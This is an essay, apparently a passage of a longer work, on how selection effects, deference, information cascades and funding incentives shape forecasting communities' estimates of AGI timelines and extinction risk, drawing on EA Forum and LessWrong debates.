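In December 2022, a post on the EA Forum claimed that effective altruism was probably going through evaporative cooling. FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange whose founder was one of the movement's biggest donors, had collapsed a month earlier. That shock was about fraud, so its effect on beliefs about AI would depend on who left, and some of those who did have explained their reasons.

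Yarrow Bouchard, who wrote the skeptical post on AGI and 2030 mentioned earlier, announced in 2025 that effective altruism no longer felt worth belonging to. AGI came first in a long list of reasons. Bouchard thought the topic had "gotten completely out of hand", pointed out that the careers organisation 80,000 Hours and the philosopher Will MacAskill had both shifted their focus almost entirely to it, and disagreed with most of what the movement was now about. The other complaints, which were unrelated to AI, included the handling of sexual harassment and racism, the influence of LessWrong's culture, impenetrable jargon and a belief among members that they were exceptionally wise.

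Bouchard still saw value in the movement of about 2015, which focused mainly on global poverty and paid little attention to AGI. The shift towards AI therefore clearly mattered to the decision, though it is impossible to say how much. Someone replied that the community is distinct from its work, and that spending on animal welfare and global health might be no lower than in 2015 or 2018.

JWS, a frequent poster on the same forum, stopped posting there for mostly philosophical reasons. JWS is a virtue ethicist who thinks people have special duties to those close to them and rejects the idea that morality is about maximising the good. JWS's friendships were also elsewhere, and JWS no longer enjoyed reading the forum. JWS had written a series arguing that AI safety is not overwhelmingly important, but didn't mention disagreement about extinction as a reason for leaving. JWS reported being more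 involved in AI safety professionally than before, while holding unorthodox views in that field. Because people can leave effective altruism while moving closer to work on AI, departures from the movement are a poor measure of departures from the debate about extinction.

Both accounts are consistent with evaporative cooling, because both writers doubted the majority's priorities. But two farewells are too few to establish a trend, and most people who lose interest in a forum stop visiting without saying what they thought.

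Some skeptics do stay and write. Besides the post on 2030, Bouchard argued on the EA Forum that investment in AI was a bubble. titotal, another regular skeptic, published a detailed critique of the forecasting model behind *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario of rapid progress. JWS praised two of the people behind the model for taking the criticism well and working with titotal in private. A few persistent critics like these can keep skeptical arguments on a forum even if many quieter doubters leave.

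Worried people leave too, which lowers the average. In the invented example, if half of the members at 50% had left after joining and everyone else had stayed, the average would have fallen from 33% to about 26%. JWS's list of prominent people who had drifted away from effective altruism or turned against it included both LessWrong's Oliver Habryka and the skeptic Nuño Sempere, so the movement was evidently losing people from different camps. JWS listed the names from memory and didn't say why each person left, so we can't tell from the list whether any of them found the group too moderate. Similarly, if the employees who fear extinction most resign from AI companies, as Jacob Coxon did, the people still working there will be less worried on average. Accusations of betrayal against those who take such jobs could drive either side out of a forum.

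### Does study make people worry?

People who work on AI safety often say that the more someone thinks about the problem, the more pessimistic they become. If so, specialists' high estimates of the risk reflect knowledge rather than selection. In an exchange on the EA Forum, an alignment researcher defended this claim from experience, describing a naturally optimistic person who had grown steadily more worried since starting to work on the problem full time. Selection alone can't produce such a change within one person. The researcher's opponent, who had read a number of the arguments and found them unconvincing, objected that nobody can count the people who do the same, since they have little reason to publish. The opponent was also willing to bet that biosecurity and climate change show the same pattern, with the most alarmed people entering the field and few leaving when they calm down.

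The people who finish reading a long argument may all agree with it even if it persuaded none of them, because those who disagreed stopped reading. Suppose an argument has five steps, and a fifth of the readers who reach each step already disbelieve it and stop there. Out of 1,000 people who start, about 672 leave, and the 328 who finish all agree with the argument.

Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, looked for a link between knowledge and concern. The survey went by email to 1,090 people, mostly authors of papers at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, along with about 100 doctoral students and some of the author's professional contacts. It drew 111 replies. Respondents rated how well they knew four concepts from the safety literature:

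| Concept | Know it well or fairly well | Never heard of it, or only heard of it |
|---|---|---|
| The AI alignment problem | 47% | 33% |
| Scalable oversight: supervising systems more capable than people | 23% | 58% |
| Instrumental convergence: the tendency of agents with different goals to seek the same means, such as survival | 21% | 63% |
| Coherent extrapolated volition: having AI pursue what people would want if they were wiser | 8% | 77% |

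The paper's abstract gives 21% as the share who had heard of instrumental convergence, but in the detailed results 21% is the share who knew it at least fairly well.

The least concerned respondents tended to be the least familiar with such ideas. Among people who knew scalable oversight, 15% agreed that humans can always turn off an AI that behaves badly, compared with 41% of the rest. The link was not strong, however. The correlation between familiarity with instrumental convergence and the belief that catastrophic risks are overstated was −0.23, so one accounts for only about 5% of the variation in the other. None of the statements respondents rated mentions extinction.

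Field suggests that skepticism may come more from not knowing the literature than from rejecting its premises, but the sample makes that hard to judge. Most of the safety researchers in it came from the Cambridge fellowship that supported the survey, and people interested in safety were probably more likely to reply, as Field acknowledges. Safety researchers also make up only 9.3% of respondents, or about ten people. Every average the paper reports for them is a multiple of one-seventh, so perhaps only seven answered those questions.

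The vocabulary test may partly measure exposure to Yudkowsky's community, since someone who recognises his phrase "coherent extrapolated volition" has probably spent time reading it. Knowing the name of an idea is also different from understanding it. Just over half of the respondents expected advanced AI to develop drives for self-preservation, though most barely knew the term "instrumental convergence". A skeptic could also argue that the most concerned respondents are the less informed ones, because they knew slightly less about ordinary machine learning.

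A correlation also cannot show whether the reading or the worry came first. The survey included a more direct test, in which Field randomly assigned respondents one of four short passages. Three contained warnings about technology, by the computer scientists Stuart Russell and Bill Joy and the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, and the fourth was a WIRED article that did not mention AGI or existential risk. Concern rose slightly after the reading, but the change was too small to distinguish from chance, and the different passages had similar effects. This is evidence against the idea that skeptics would change their minds as soon as they encountered the arguments. It provides little evidence about the effect of long study, since the reading took under five minutes and only 87 people continued past it, or about 22 per passage.

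A better experiment would use a lottery to assign some machine-learning students to a long course on AI safety, whether or not the subject interested them. A year later, it would compare their estimates of extinction risk with those of the other students, keeping anyone who dropped out of the course in the comparison. If estimates rose more among the students assigned to the course, selection could not explain the difference. Spending months with worried teachers still could, so the experiment would need a second course in which skeptics taught the same material.

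## Deference and information cascades

Many people who give a date for the arrival of advanced AI moved toward the date of someone they trusted instead of working it out themselves. Forum users call this deference. It is often sensible, since nobody has time to study every important question, but a group whose members copy one another can look much better informed than it is.

### How a cascade starts

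Copying can lead a group to the wrong choice even when everyone in it reasons perfectly. *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) models people who decide one after another whether to adopt a behaviour. Each person sees what earlier people chose but not why. Suppose the behaviour is planning a career around AGI arriving within ten years. Before anyone sees evidence, AGI is equally likely to arrive within ten years or later. Each person then gets a piece of private evidence that has a two-in-three chance of pointing to the right answer.

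The first person follows their own evidence. If the second person's evidence agrees with that choice, they make the same choice. If it disagrees, the two pieces of evidence cancel out and the second person tosses a coin.

Suppose the first two people both plan for early AGI. The third can infer that the first had evidence for it, which is worth odds of 2 to 1. The second person's choice is weaker evidence, because it might have come from the coin flip. If AGI is coming early, the second person also plans for early AGI with probability 2/3 + (1/3 × 1/2) = 5/6. If AGI is coming late, that probability is 1/3 + (2/3 × 1/2) = 2/3. Dividing 5/6 by 2/3 gives 5/4, so the two choices together are worth odds of 2 × 5/4, or 2.5 to 1. If the third person's own evidence points to late AGI, it halves those odds to 1.25 to 1, which still leaves a 56% chance of early AGI. The third person therefore plans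 for early AGI whatever their own evidence suggests.

The fourth person knows this, so they learn nothing from the third person's choice. The fourth person is in the same position as the third and copies too, as does everyone after them. This is an information cascade, in which people copy earlier choices and ignore their own evidence, so later agreement adds no information.

The first two people's evidence determines whether a cascade starts and whether it is correct:

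| Evidence of the first two people | Chance | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 4/9 | Correct cascade |
| First right, second wrong | 2/9 | Correct cascade half the time, otherwise none yet |
| First wrong, second right | 2/9 | Wrong cascade half the time, otherwise none yet |
| Both wrong | 1/9 | Wrong cascade |

Adding these up gives a 5/9 chance of a correct cascade, a 2/9 chance of a wrong one and a 2/9 chance of neither. If neither has started, the first two choices cancel out, and the third person is in the same position as the first. The chance that no cascade has begun after ten people is (2/9)⁵, or about 1 in 1,800. In the long run, 2 in 7 cascades, or about 29%, are wrong.

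A person relying only on their own evidence would be wrong 33% of the time, and a crowd of thousands in a cascade does hardly better. If 101 people shared their evidence and went with the majority, they would be wrong less than 0.1% of the time.

Cascades are also easy to break. If everyone sees one further piece of evidence for late AGI, the odds halve from 2.5:1 to 1.25:1. The next person whose own evidence also points to late AGI will then act on it, so others can again learn from people's choices. Even a nearly unanimous group can therefore change its mind after a small surprise. Bikhchandani and colleagues used this fragility to explain why fashions and social attitudes can reverse suddenly.

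Anderson and Holt (1997), in *Information Cascades in the Laboratory*, tested the idea with volunteers. The experimenters picked one of two urns without showing which. Each volunteer in turn saw a private draw from it and announced a guess about which urn it was, and the experimenters paid for correct guesses. When the early guesses agreed on one urn, it was rational for later volunteers to follow them regardless of their own draws. Cascades formed in most of the rounds where this happened. Other economists have since replicated the result. But the original sequences of guesses were short, so they provide little evidence about how long a cascade lasts.

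Unlike people in the model's queue, forum users can explain their reasons as well as state their conclusions. They can also give probabilities, so someone who says 25% when everyone else says 30% reveals a doubt that a yes-or-no choice would hide. The model fits career and funding decisions better, because outsiders see those choices but often don't know the evidence behind them.

### Ten people with one source

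An information cascade can form without anyone making a mistake in reasoning. In the standard model, people choose one after another, and each can work out which earlier choices were copies and ignore them. Forum readers usually can't tell which opinions about AI risk are copied, so they may count the same evidence several times.

Suppose a listener thinks a claim is equally likely to be true or false. She then hears a report that someone would be twice as likely to make if the claim were true as if it were false, which raises the odds to 2 to 1, or 67%. Nine more people repeat that report to her. If she treats all ten as independent, she doubles the odds ten times and arrives at 1,024 to 1, or 99.9%. The correct figure is still 67%. If the ten people had drawn on three independent reports of the same strength, the correct odds would be 8 to 1, or 89%.

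In *When reporting AI timelines, be clear who you're deferring to* (2022), Sam Clarke warned forum users about this mistake. He suspected that few of the people who quoted timelines had formed an independent impression, and that all the community's knowledge on the subject might come from "the same (e.g.) ten people". He worried that people would become overconfident, and that hearing the same views repeatedly would lead the community to think it had more or less settled the question. He also expected groups that mostly talk among themselves to converge on a date without good reason. He thought discussions of p(doom) probably had the same problem.

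His remedy was for people to say where their number came from. Someone might say, for instance, that they spent half an hour putting their own guesses into another person's framework, got 2030, and didn't check the framework's assumptions. A listener who hears ten people credit the same forecaster can then count that forecaster once.

A commenter described a chain of deference from 2018. More than a dozen people had said that AI was about to reach a milestone, and when asked why, they said that smart people they trusted thought so. The commenter talked to a couple of those smart people, who had heard it from others like them and from Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind. About a year later, Hassabis turned out to be right, so a chain like this can pass on a good forecast.

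Even people who think they have weighed the evidence may be deferring. Another commenter pointed out that when a trusted person gives technical reasons for a date, the listener may accept the date because of the person and remember only the reasons. The listener also probably hasn't heard the best counterarguments. Clarke replied elsewhere in the discussion that being persuaded by someone's argument does not count as deference. That definition is reasonable, but to apply it, people have to know whether they were persuaded by the argument or trusted the person who made it.

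### Whom forum users said they followed

In October 2022, Clarke also surveyed 91 users of the EA Forum and LessWrong, asking whom they deferred to most, second most and third most on AI timelines. The two most common answers were their own independent impressions and Ajeya Cotra, and each came up at least twice as often as the third most common answer. Cotra worked at Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety research, and had written a report that used the computing power AI might need to estimate when it would arrive.

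Daniel Kokotajlo, Paul Christiano, Yudkowsky and Holden Karnofsky formed a middle group, well ahead of everyone below them. Giving three points for a first choice, two for a second and one for a third changed the order slightly but not the overall picture. Some of the people named relied on similar assumptions, so respondents who named different people were not always drawing on different evidence. Clarke and his coauthor therefore tried counting Cotra, Karnofsky, Christiano and Cotra's report as a single cluster.

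The results only partly fit Clarke's suspicion. Respondents deferred mostly to a few people, but more of them than expected claimed a view of their own. Some may have exaggerated their independence, since commenters noted that people on these forums take pride in having an independent view. The people named less often may themselves have deferred to those named most, which would make deference more concentrated than the results show. Anyone could answer the survey, so its respondents were probably not typical of forum users, let alone of people who make decisions based on timelines. The survey also did not measure how far respondents had shifted their views toward those of the people they named.

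The survey is now four years old, and nobody seems to have repeated it. In the 2026 LessWrong thread *Broad Timelines*, a commenter praised the forecasting work of Kokotajlo and his colleague Eli Lifland, two of the people behind *AI 2027*, but thought such work was limited to "a handful of thinkers". This suggests that detailed forecasts still come from only a few people. Only a new survey could show how many people adopt those forecasts without checking them.

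### How much weight to give Yudkowsky

In 2022 Ben Garfinkel, a researcher on AI governance, argued on the EA Forum that people gave too much weight to Yudkowsky's estimates of AI risk. He was responding to a post in which Yudkowsky treated everyone's death from AI as nearly certain. Garfinkel thought the post contained no substantial new argument, yet it had a large effect on the community. He took this as a sign that people were responding to Yudkowsky's opinion.

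Garfinkel granted that Yudkowsky had probably thought about the subject for longer than anyone else and had developed many of the original arguments. But he argued that Yudkowsky had made dramatic and overconfident predictions about technology at every stage of his career. When Yudkowsky was young, for example, he expected nanotechnology to kill everyone fairly soon and devoted himself to preventing it. Garfinkel found this strikingly similar to Yudkowsky's current prediction about AI. He concluded that Yudkowsky's estimates deserved no more weight than those of other established alignment researchers.

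Garfinkel also argued that the first person to take an idea seriously isn't necessarily the best judge of whether it is true. A pioneer may be attached to the idea, and may have been early because he believed it before the evidence justified it. Someone who began as a skeptic and was later persuaded has at least shown that they can change their mind.

Richard Ngo, an alignment researcher, made the most detailed reply. He agreed that Yudkowsky tended to be overconfident, but thought that a mixed record came with working on a new subject, and that many people with cleaner records had never made a bold claim. Ngo also thought that deference was mainly useful for deciding which ideas deserve attention, and that exact probabilities mattered less. On that measure, in his view, Yudkowsky had done very well, since effective altruism had moved strongly in his direction over the previous decade.

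This last point is weak if effective altruists moved toward Yudkowsky's views because they deferred to him, since their agreement then can't be evidence that he deserved that deference.

Ngo proposed correcting for Yudkowsky's overconfidence but still giving his worldview considerable weight. Suppose Ngo thinks a claim is 10% likely and Yudkowsky thinks it is 90% likely. Halving Yudkowsky's figure to correct for overconfidence gives 45%. If Ngo gives this corrected figure 30% of the weight and his own 70%, he gets 0.3 × 45% + 0.7 × 10%, or about 20%. Ngo considered a doubling like this small compared with the other uncertainties in deciding which AI safety projects to fund.

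Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, answered that the choice of probability could matter far more. Work to prevent extinction from engineered pandemics makes a difference only if AI does not kill everyone. Someone who is 99.99% sure that AI will do so should therefore value that work at a ten-thousandth of what it would otherwise be worth, while someone who puts the risk below 50% should discount it by less than half. Shah had heard the 99.99% figure second-hand, and another participant doubted that Yudkowsky held it, but the argument applies to any estimate close to certainty.

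Ngo and Shah were partly discussing different uses of deference. A researcher looking for new ideas can learn a lot from someone whose probabilities are unreliable, but a donor choosing between AI and pandemics needs reliable ones. Garfinkel's criticism applies mainly to the donor's problem. He admitted that his evidence was incomplete, because he had picked the examples that came to mind and had not balanced them with Yudkowsky's successes. A fairer test would collect all of Yudkowsky's dated predictions, or a random sample, and score them alongside those of other researchers from the same years.

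Deference can also affect what people work on. In *The problem of graceful deference* (2025), Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, who once worked for the institute Yudkowsky founded, recalls giving technical reasons in 2016 for his research on decision theory. He wishes he had said he was doing it mainly because Yudkowsky was. He thinks deference of this kind led the whole group to put too much effort into technical research and too little into persuading people not to build AGI. Independent researchers make different mistakes, which partly cancel out, but people who take their strategy from one person share that person's mistakes.

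Benson-Tilsen still considers Yudkowsky the best strategic thinker on the subject. Wei Dai, who has written about AI risk for many years, objected that some of Yudkowsky's mistakes had been obvious at the time. He gave the example of the idea that a small team could win the race to AGI while making it safe. Dai thought people who planned to spend a career on the problem could have formed their own judgement, and he blamed Yudkowsky's confident style for some of the deference. Benson-Tilsen replied that he had told dozens of newcomers to defer less, but that a beginner can't become an expert on every strategic question at once.

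### Earlier or later?

In the cascade model, a group can converge on early or late predicted dates, depending on who speaks first and what evidence they happen to have. Forum users have blamed cascades for both kinds of prediction.

Benson-Tilsen thinks deference and information cascades now favour early dates for AGI. *The problem of graceful deference* describes the belief that AGI is less than a decade away as somewhat overconfident and less of a consensus than it seems. In a LessWrong discussion, he argued that many people with short timelines can repeat good arguments for them but did not form their views through those arguments. His evidence was that they had no examples that survived questioning and no interesting open questions of their own.

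One participant replied that he had evaluated the arguments even though he hadn't invented them. He also cited OpenAI's o1 and o3, models trained to reason at length before answering, as direct evidence of fast progress. Another participant doubted that success on short tasks with easily checked answers would extend to all of science. Another commenter observed that most people hold most beliefs on trust when the facts are hard to verify. Benson-Tilsen largely agreed, but thought trust was a poor guide on a question with so much uncertainty and hype.

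In an earlier post, he reluctantly gave his own median as around 2075. He was reluctant partly because he thought that publishing such numbers contributes to cascades. He also has a practical reason to dislike short timelines, because he supports work on enhancing human intelligence, which would take decades to produce results. He recalled asking more than five funders about this work, and all of them said that AGI would come too soon for it to matter.

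A few years earlier, Kokotajlo had made the opposite claim, that cascades were one of the main reasons timelines were as long as they were. He was replying to an opponent who warned that he was presenting his own view as the consensus and might start a cascade toward early dates. Cotra's report at the time put the median date for transformative AI at around 2050 or 2055, and Kokotajlo had objected to people calling a ten-year forecast "short" without also calling a twenty-year forecast "long". The two agreed to give numbers instead of using "short" and "long".

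Kokotajlo offered two pieces of evidence and called both weak. In a poll attached to one of his posts, the dates people gave based on their independent impressions were notably earlier than the dates they gave after considering other people's views. He also thought that people who expected AGI within 15 years often kept quiet or were vague about their reasons because they feared spreading dangerous ideas. Short timelines also seemed stranger to the public, which gave people another reason not to mention them.

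The poll suggests that deference moved those respondents toward later dates. It doesn't show that they were in a cascade, since the outside experts they deferred to may have had good reasons of their own. Readers of a post by Kokotajlo may also have been more likely than most people to expect AGI early.

Both claims could be right about their own time. Forethought's *Broad Timelines* (2026), the essay that prompted the LessWrong thread of the same name, cites Helen Toner's observation that the terms have changed meaning. Before ChatGPT, a short timeline meant roughly 10 to 20 years, and people with long timelines saw no sign of AGI arriving in the next 30. The essay's example of a long timeline is Ege Erdil's median of 2045 for the full automation of remote work. A cascade that reversed could produce this shift, but so could thousands of people independently noticing the same improvements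 in AI.

Repeating the poll with a wider range of forum users could show whether deference now makes the dates people give earlier or later. If Benson-Tilsen is right, the dates people give after deferring should usually be earlier than their independent impressions. He has cited his experience of conversations and funders but has not offered this comparison.

### Why people defer anyway

*Why should I have opinions about AI timelines*, a LessWrong post from March 2026, lists the usual reasons to defer: life is too short to work everything out from scratch, experts have information that nobody can get just by thinking, combined forecasts have tended to beat individual ones, and beginners are poor judges of their own reasoning. Its author couldn't see how to improve on people who had spent thousands of hours on the question, and half-jokingly considered assigning a forecaster to each face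 of a die, rolling it and planning a career around the result.

Someone still has to choose the six forecasters for the die. Picking superforecasters favors a proven record, while picking the heads of AI companies favors inside information. In the EA Forum discussion *Large epistemological concerns I should maybe have about EA*, someone asked whether they could do better on extinction than defer to the largest and smartest group of experts, which they took to be effective altruists. Someone replied that most effective altruists who discuss AI aren't experts on it, and that AI researchers or even the world at large would be a better choice. Deferring to either of those groups instead would probably change the answer. Skeptics also defer when they dismiss extinction because LeCun does.

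The March post eventually rejects blind deference, though it doesn't claim that a beginner could outdo Kokotajlo or Cotra. Someone who has only copied a date can't tell how new evidence should change it. Surveys and prediction markets also lose their value when participants copy one another. The post recommends choosing sources carefully and learning enough to understand why they believe what they do.

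The cascade model makes the second of these reasons more precise by showing how advice to defer can be good for each person who follows it but bad for the group. The third person in the queue is better off copying two predecessors who agree, since they are right 71% of the time and the third person's own evidence is right only 67% of the time. But when the third person copies, everyone later in the queue never learns what that person's evidence was.

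Saying "I think this mainly because Yudkowsky does", as Benson-Tilsen recommends, would prevent double counting, but people would also have to report their independent impressions to recover that lost evidence. One LessWrong commenter wants people to state only those impressions, even if they are less accurate, because others learn more from them. Readers could mistake a rough personal impression for a considered forecast, so it helps to give both numbers and say which is which.

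An independent impression is most useful when it draws on knowledge that the rest of the group lacks. A person who has read only Cotra's report and found it convincing will mostly repeat Cotra. A commenter on Clarke's post complained that the forums neglect whole fields that might be relevant to timelines, including electrical engineering, cognitive science and the history of technology. The same commenter described "anti-deference", in which people who distrust a skeptic such as Gary Marcus become more confident that AGI is near because he says it isn't. These people still let someone else determine their view, and they may miss whatever the skeptic knows that they don't.

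## Incentives to forecast early or late arrival of advanced AI

Forum users have accused one another of letting their employers, funders or reputations influence when they predict advanced AI will arrive. In 2019 the accusation was that financial incentives favoured early dates, while in 2025 Yudkowsky accused one of the field's biggest funders of favouring late ones.

### "The AI Timelines Scam"

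In July 2019, Jessica Taylor, who had worked at Yudkowsky's Machine Intelligence Research Institute, published "The AI Timelines Scam". She argued that several pressures were pushing public forecasts of AGI toward early dates. One was that the head of an AI project has to convince funders it is worth the cost, and a project that might produce AGI in ten years looks more valuable than one that might contribute to it in sixty. Optimists therefore find it easier to raise money, and the public hears more from them.

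Secrecy makes it hard to check forecasts that AGI will arrive soon. An organisation that makes such a forecast can decline to explain it, on the grounds that its reasons would help others build AGI faster. That may be true, but an organisation with no good reasons could say the same, and outsiders couldn't tell the difference.

Taylor also thought AI researchers treated public critics as a nuisance. Her example was Gary Marcus, who had said for years that deep learning, the method behind most recent AI, needed additions before it could reason. If researchers already knew this, Taylor argued, they had reason to doubt early dates, and the many outsiders who expected AGI soon had been duped. She cited a survey in which 73% of technology executives expected the singularity, when AI transforms the world beyond recognition, within ten years.

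The evidence about Marcus was weaker than it looked. One commenter thought researchers had objected mainly to Marcus claiming credit, since he had quoted another scientist and added that he had been saying much the same since 2012. Another person Taylor had quoted, who was even more skeptical than Marcus about AGI arriving soon, complained of being taken slightly out of context, and Taylor added a note to the essay.

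Scott Alexander replied that Taylor could have written an equally convincing essay about bias toward late dates, or toward either American political party, so her essay shouldn't change anyone's mind. Taylor answered that she couldn't have written the opposite essay without lying, and that courts don't dismiss a case just because a lawyer can argue for anything. She accepted that people also face pressure toward mainstream opinions, including fairly late dates. Alexander wanted someone to compare the two pressures, for instance by asking AI researchers what they would feel uncomfortable saying.

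Another commenter's points could support the opposite argument, that researchers have incentives to forecast late arrival. The commenter wrote that most AI researchers at the time favoured late dates, and gave Hinton, LeCun, Yoshua Bengio and Rodney Brooks as examples. Researchers who remembered the "AI winters", when funding collapsed after earlier promises failed, were afraid that hype would cause another, so they had a financial reason to sound cautious. An early forecast can help one project raise money now, but the whole field can lose funding if the date passes and the forecast proves wrong.

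Alexander also pointed out that most of the people he knew who argued for early dates worked at non-profits, so business incentives couldn't explain much. Someone replied that non-profits and universities benefit too, because a very dangerous technology creates demand for advice about it.

Alexander also objected to the word "scam", saying Taylor was using the language of fraud for "honest reporting of unconsciously biased reasoning". Taylor replied that she didn't know how conscious Bernie Madoff was of lying, but that he ran a vast pyramid scheme either way. She is right that sincerity doesn't make a forecast more credible if funding would have led to the same forecast anyway. But the distinction matters when talking to forecasters, since a biased person may respond to new evidence, while someone accused of fraud will mostly defend their honesty.

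Taylor acknowledged that she would have written a different essay, or none, if she had found the technical arguments for early AGI convincing. So she had judged the belief wrong before she offered a social explanation for it. C. S. Lewis mocked this order of reasoning, though Taylor was open about using it.

Six years later, a commenter returned to the discussion and admitted having been "way too bearish" about AI's practical and economic impact. The commenter said AI's boosters had been right in 2019 that people underrated it, "whatever their incentives", though AGI was perhaps the wrong word for what was coming. This doesn't refute Taylor, who was writing about AGI, but it shows that people with a reason to exaggerate can still be closer to the truth than those who discount their claims.

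### Open Philanthropy's late date

Open Philanthropy asked Cotra for her 2020 report on AI timelines. She estimated the computing power that AI might need from several biological comparisons, or anchors, and her median arrival date was about 2050. *Biological Anchors*, an essay on Astral Codex Ten, says that the foundation probably controlled most of the money in AI safety, so its opinion mattered to anyone looking for a grant.

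In *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*, Yudkowsky (2025) claimed that Open Philanthropy and the effective altruists around Oxford had held badly mistaken views on when AI would arrive and how dangerous it would be, and that these views had determined what got funded. He recalled staff telling him in person that two reports represented the outlook his institute would have to satisfy to get money. The reports were Cotra's and one by Joe Carlsmith that put the risk from power-seeking AI at about 5%. Yudkowsky had been making this claim privately, felt guilty that nobody had been able to answer it, and asked readers to prove him wrong.

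He granted that the foundation's staff were earnest, but he thought they had failed to keep "what plays well with our funders and friends" from shaping their dates, and hadn't realised how difficult that was. He blamed the foundation more than Cotra, because it had chosen whom to ask. A comment under *Contra Alexander's half defence of bio anchors*, a LessWrong post that largely takes Yudkowsky's side, describes how this could happen without dishonesty. A bureaucracy gives the job to someone who will sincerely reach a conclusion that "doesn't shock the bureaucracy". This would be a selection effect, like those that affect forum membership.

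Yudkowsky wanted evidence that, before ChatGPT came out in late 2022, people who expected advanced AI sooner or thought it more dangerous had controlled substantial funding at Open Philanthropy, or that the foundation had put its reputation behind their views. He said he would not be impressed if it had only let staff voice dissent internally.

In the LessWrong comments on *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*, a commenter with knowledge of the foundation wrote that many staff had median timelines of under thirty years and put the risk above 10%. The commenter had the impression that most of the foundation's AI safety money went to work aimed at earlier and more dangerous scenarios than those in the two reports. Yudkowsky answered that money given "just in case" tends to pay for papers that do more harm than good. The commenter said this poorly described what the staff had thought.

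The evidence on publicity is less favourable to Open Philanthropy. A report by Tom Davidson, which pointed to earlier dates and very rapid progress, came out two months after ChatGPT. An engineer on the project confirmed that the basic model had existed since December 2021 and that Davidson had spent the next year adding features, answering feedback and checking the results. The foundation therefore probably did not delay the report until its conclusions were respectable. Still, before ChatGPT, readers of the foundation's published work would have found Cotra's date but not Davidson's.

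Another commenter recalled a confidential talk in 2018 by about two people close to Open Philanthropy. They took early dates seriously but didn't want this known, because they feared others would conclude that AI was important to get involved in without also seeing the danger. Taylor had worried that secrecy protects early dates from criticism. If this recollection is accurate, secrecy also meant that outsiders saw later dates than insiders believed.

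Toby Ord, an Oxford philosopher, replied with figures from 2017, when he had asked colleagues at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute to draw curves showing how likely AGI was by each year. Participants couldn't see one another's curves. The eight medians were 2024, 2032, 2034, 2034, 2034, 2035, 2054 and 2079. Ord thought these results had held up well and that Yudkowsky was wrong about Oxford. MacAskill added that people around Open Philanthropy generally expected AI sooner than Cotra's report did. These replies are strong evidence against the claim that everyone close to the funders believed in late dates, though some people may still have found late dates easier to publish.

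### Whether social pressure produced the estimate

*What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), also by Alexander, credits Cotra with foreseeing the AI boom but says a date in the 2050s "no longer seems plausible". The Astral Codex Ten Podcast (2026), which carries the same essay, notes that by 2022 Cotra had moved her own date to 2040. Alexander attributes the error mainly to underestimating algorithmic progress, the rate at which researchers find ways to get the same performance from less computing.

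One reader proposed instead that social pressure might have more or less settled the answer beforehand, so that if Cotra had used a higher rate of algorithmic progress, she would have adjusted something else to keep the date sounding reasonable. The reader meant ordinary motivated reasoning and didn't accuse her of deceit. As evidence, the reader noted that Cotra and Carlsmith both later revised their estimates in the same direction as opinion around them. Cotra attributed her revision mainly to further thought and conversation, but the reader saw no clear reason why these should have moved her the same way as everyone else.

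Alexander had considered this possibility but came to believe it less as he looked into the details. Only one study of algorithmic progress existed when Cotra did the work, so she had little choice of figure. She had rounded it down, but rounding it up would still have given a date that was much too late. The reader replied that Cotra's own revision listed about five changes that brought the date forward, so a reasonable version of her model could have given an earlier date from the start. The reader also conceded that the pressure hypothesis was "worryingly difficult to properly falsify" and didn't want it to discourage people from building models in good faith.

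The choice of inputs left room for pressure to influence forecasts. Kokotajlo remembered changing each input in Cotra's spreadsheet to what he thought was right and getting a median of around 2030. Yudkowsky asked why people didn't admit that intuition came first if the method could give 2030 as easily as 2050. Kokotajlo thought working with the model had changed his intuitions, though he agreed that people often fit models to what they already believe.

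An honest mistake could have produced the same result. *Contra Alexander's half defence of bio anchors* describes the report as the work of a thoughtful person acting in good faith and blames its method. Rough estimates often work because errors partly cancel. If someone multiplies five guesses, each off by a factor of two in a random direction, the result is typically off by a factor between four and five. But a single guess with no connection to reality can ruin the whole calculation. One of Cotra's anchors was all the computing done by animals during human evolution, and over 90% of that took place in nematodes, which are tiny worms.

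If the pressure came from Open Philanthropy, forecasters elsewhere should have made smaller errors, but on at least one question they made larger ones. Cotra's report predicted in 2020 that developers would spend $1 billion on a single training run in 2025. According to a commenter on Yudkowsky's post, superforecasters in 2022 expected the largest run to cost $35 million in 2024 and $300 million in 2050. The commenter concluded that nearly everyone had underestimated AI. Yudkowsky suggested that Open Philanthropy might have let the superforecasters know that it welcomed disagreement only if it favored later dates and lower risk. But if pressure from Open Philanthropy can explain both employees who agree with the foundation and outsiders who don't, the hypothesis is hard to disprove.

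Some people deny that Cotra's forecast has failed. Matthew Barnett pointed out that she was predicting AI able to speed up world economic growth tenfold, to 20% or 30% a year. His own median for that was around 2045. The median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel also still gives 2050 for AGI, if it comes before 2100. Alexander's verdict on the 2050s fairly summarizes opinion among people who follow AI forecasting closely, but Cotra's forecast could still turn out to be right. titotal similarly argued, about Yudkowsky's post, that nobody can call a date bad before the event has happened.

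Another commenter compared Cotra's record with Yudkowsky's. In December 2022 Yudkowsky wrote that people conceiving a child then "may have a fair chance" of seeing it reach kindergarten, which the commenter read as a median of about 2028 for AI killing everyone. The commenter thought Cotra will have been closer if AI capable of killing everyone arrives after 2037. Yudkowsky replied that he had told Cotra that neither of them knew, and that he had called her date too late only because people insisted he say whether it was too early or too late.

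### The title "AI 2027"

The discussion of Cotra turned into an argument about the incentive to forecast early arrival. Yudkowsky wrote that the title of *AI 2027* gave up credibility in 2027 for the short-term benefit of looking like a prophet, at the expense of more cooperative people. Whoever publishes a striking date gets the benefit, but if the year passes uneventfully, the public may stop listening to everyone who warns about AI. Yudkowsky had long been telling people to stop trading timelines like "astrological signs", and complained that they now traded p(doom) values instead.

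Kokotajlo was surprised, because his team had interviewed Yudkowsky early in the project and he was fairly confident they would have changed the title if Yudkowsky had objected. Yudkowsky said he hadn't objected because he expected it to have no effect, and that this may have been a mistake. Kokotajlo at first recalled arguing for "What Superintelligence Looks Like", but then looked up a survey the team had used to choose the name and found that he had ranked it third, behind "What 2027 Looks Like" and "Crunchtime 2027". In hindsight he thought that only his third choice would have been better than the published title, though its web address, superintelligence2027.com, also included the year.

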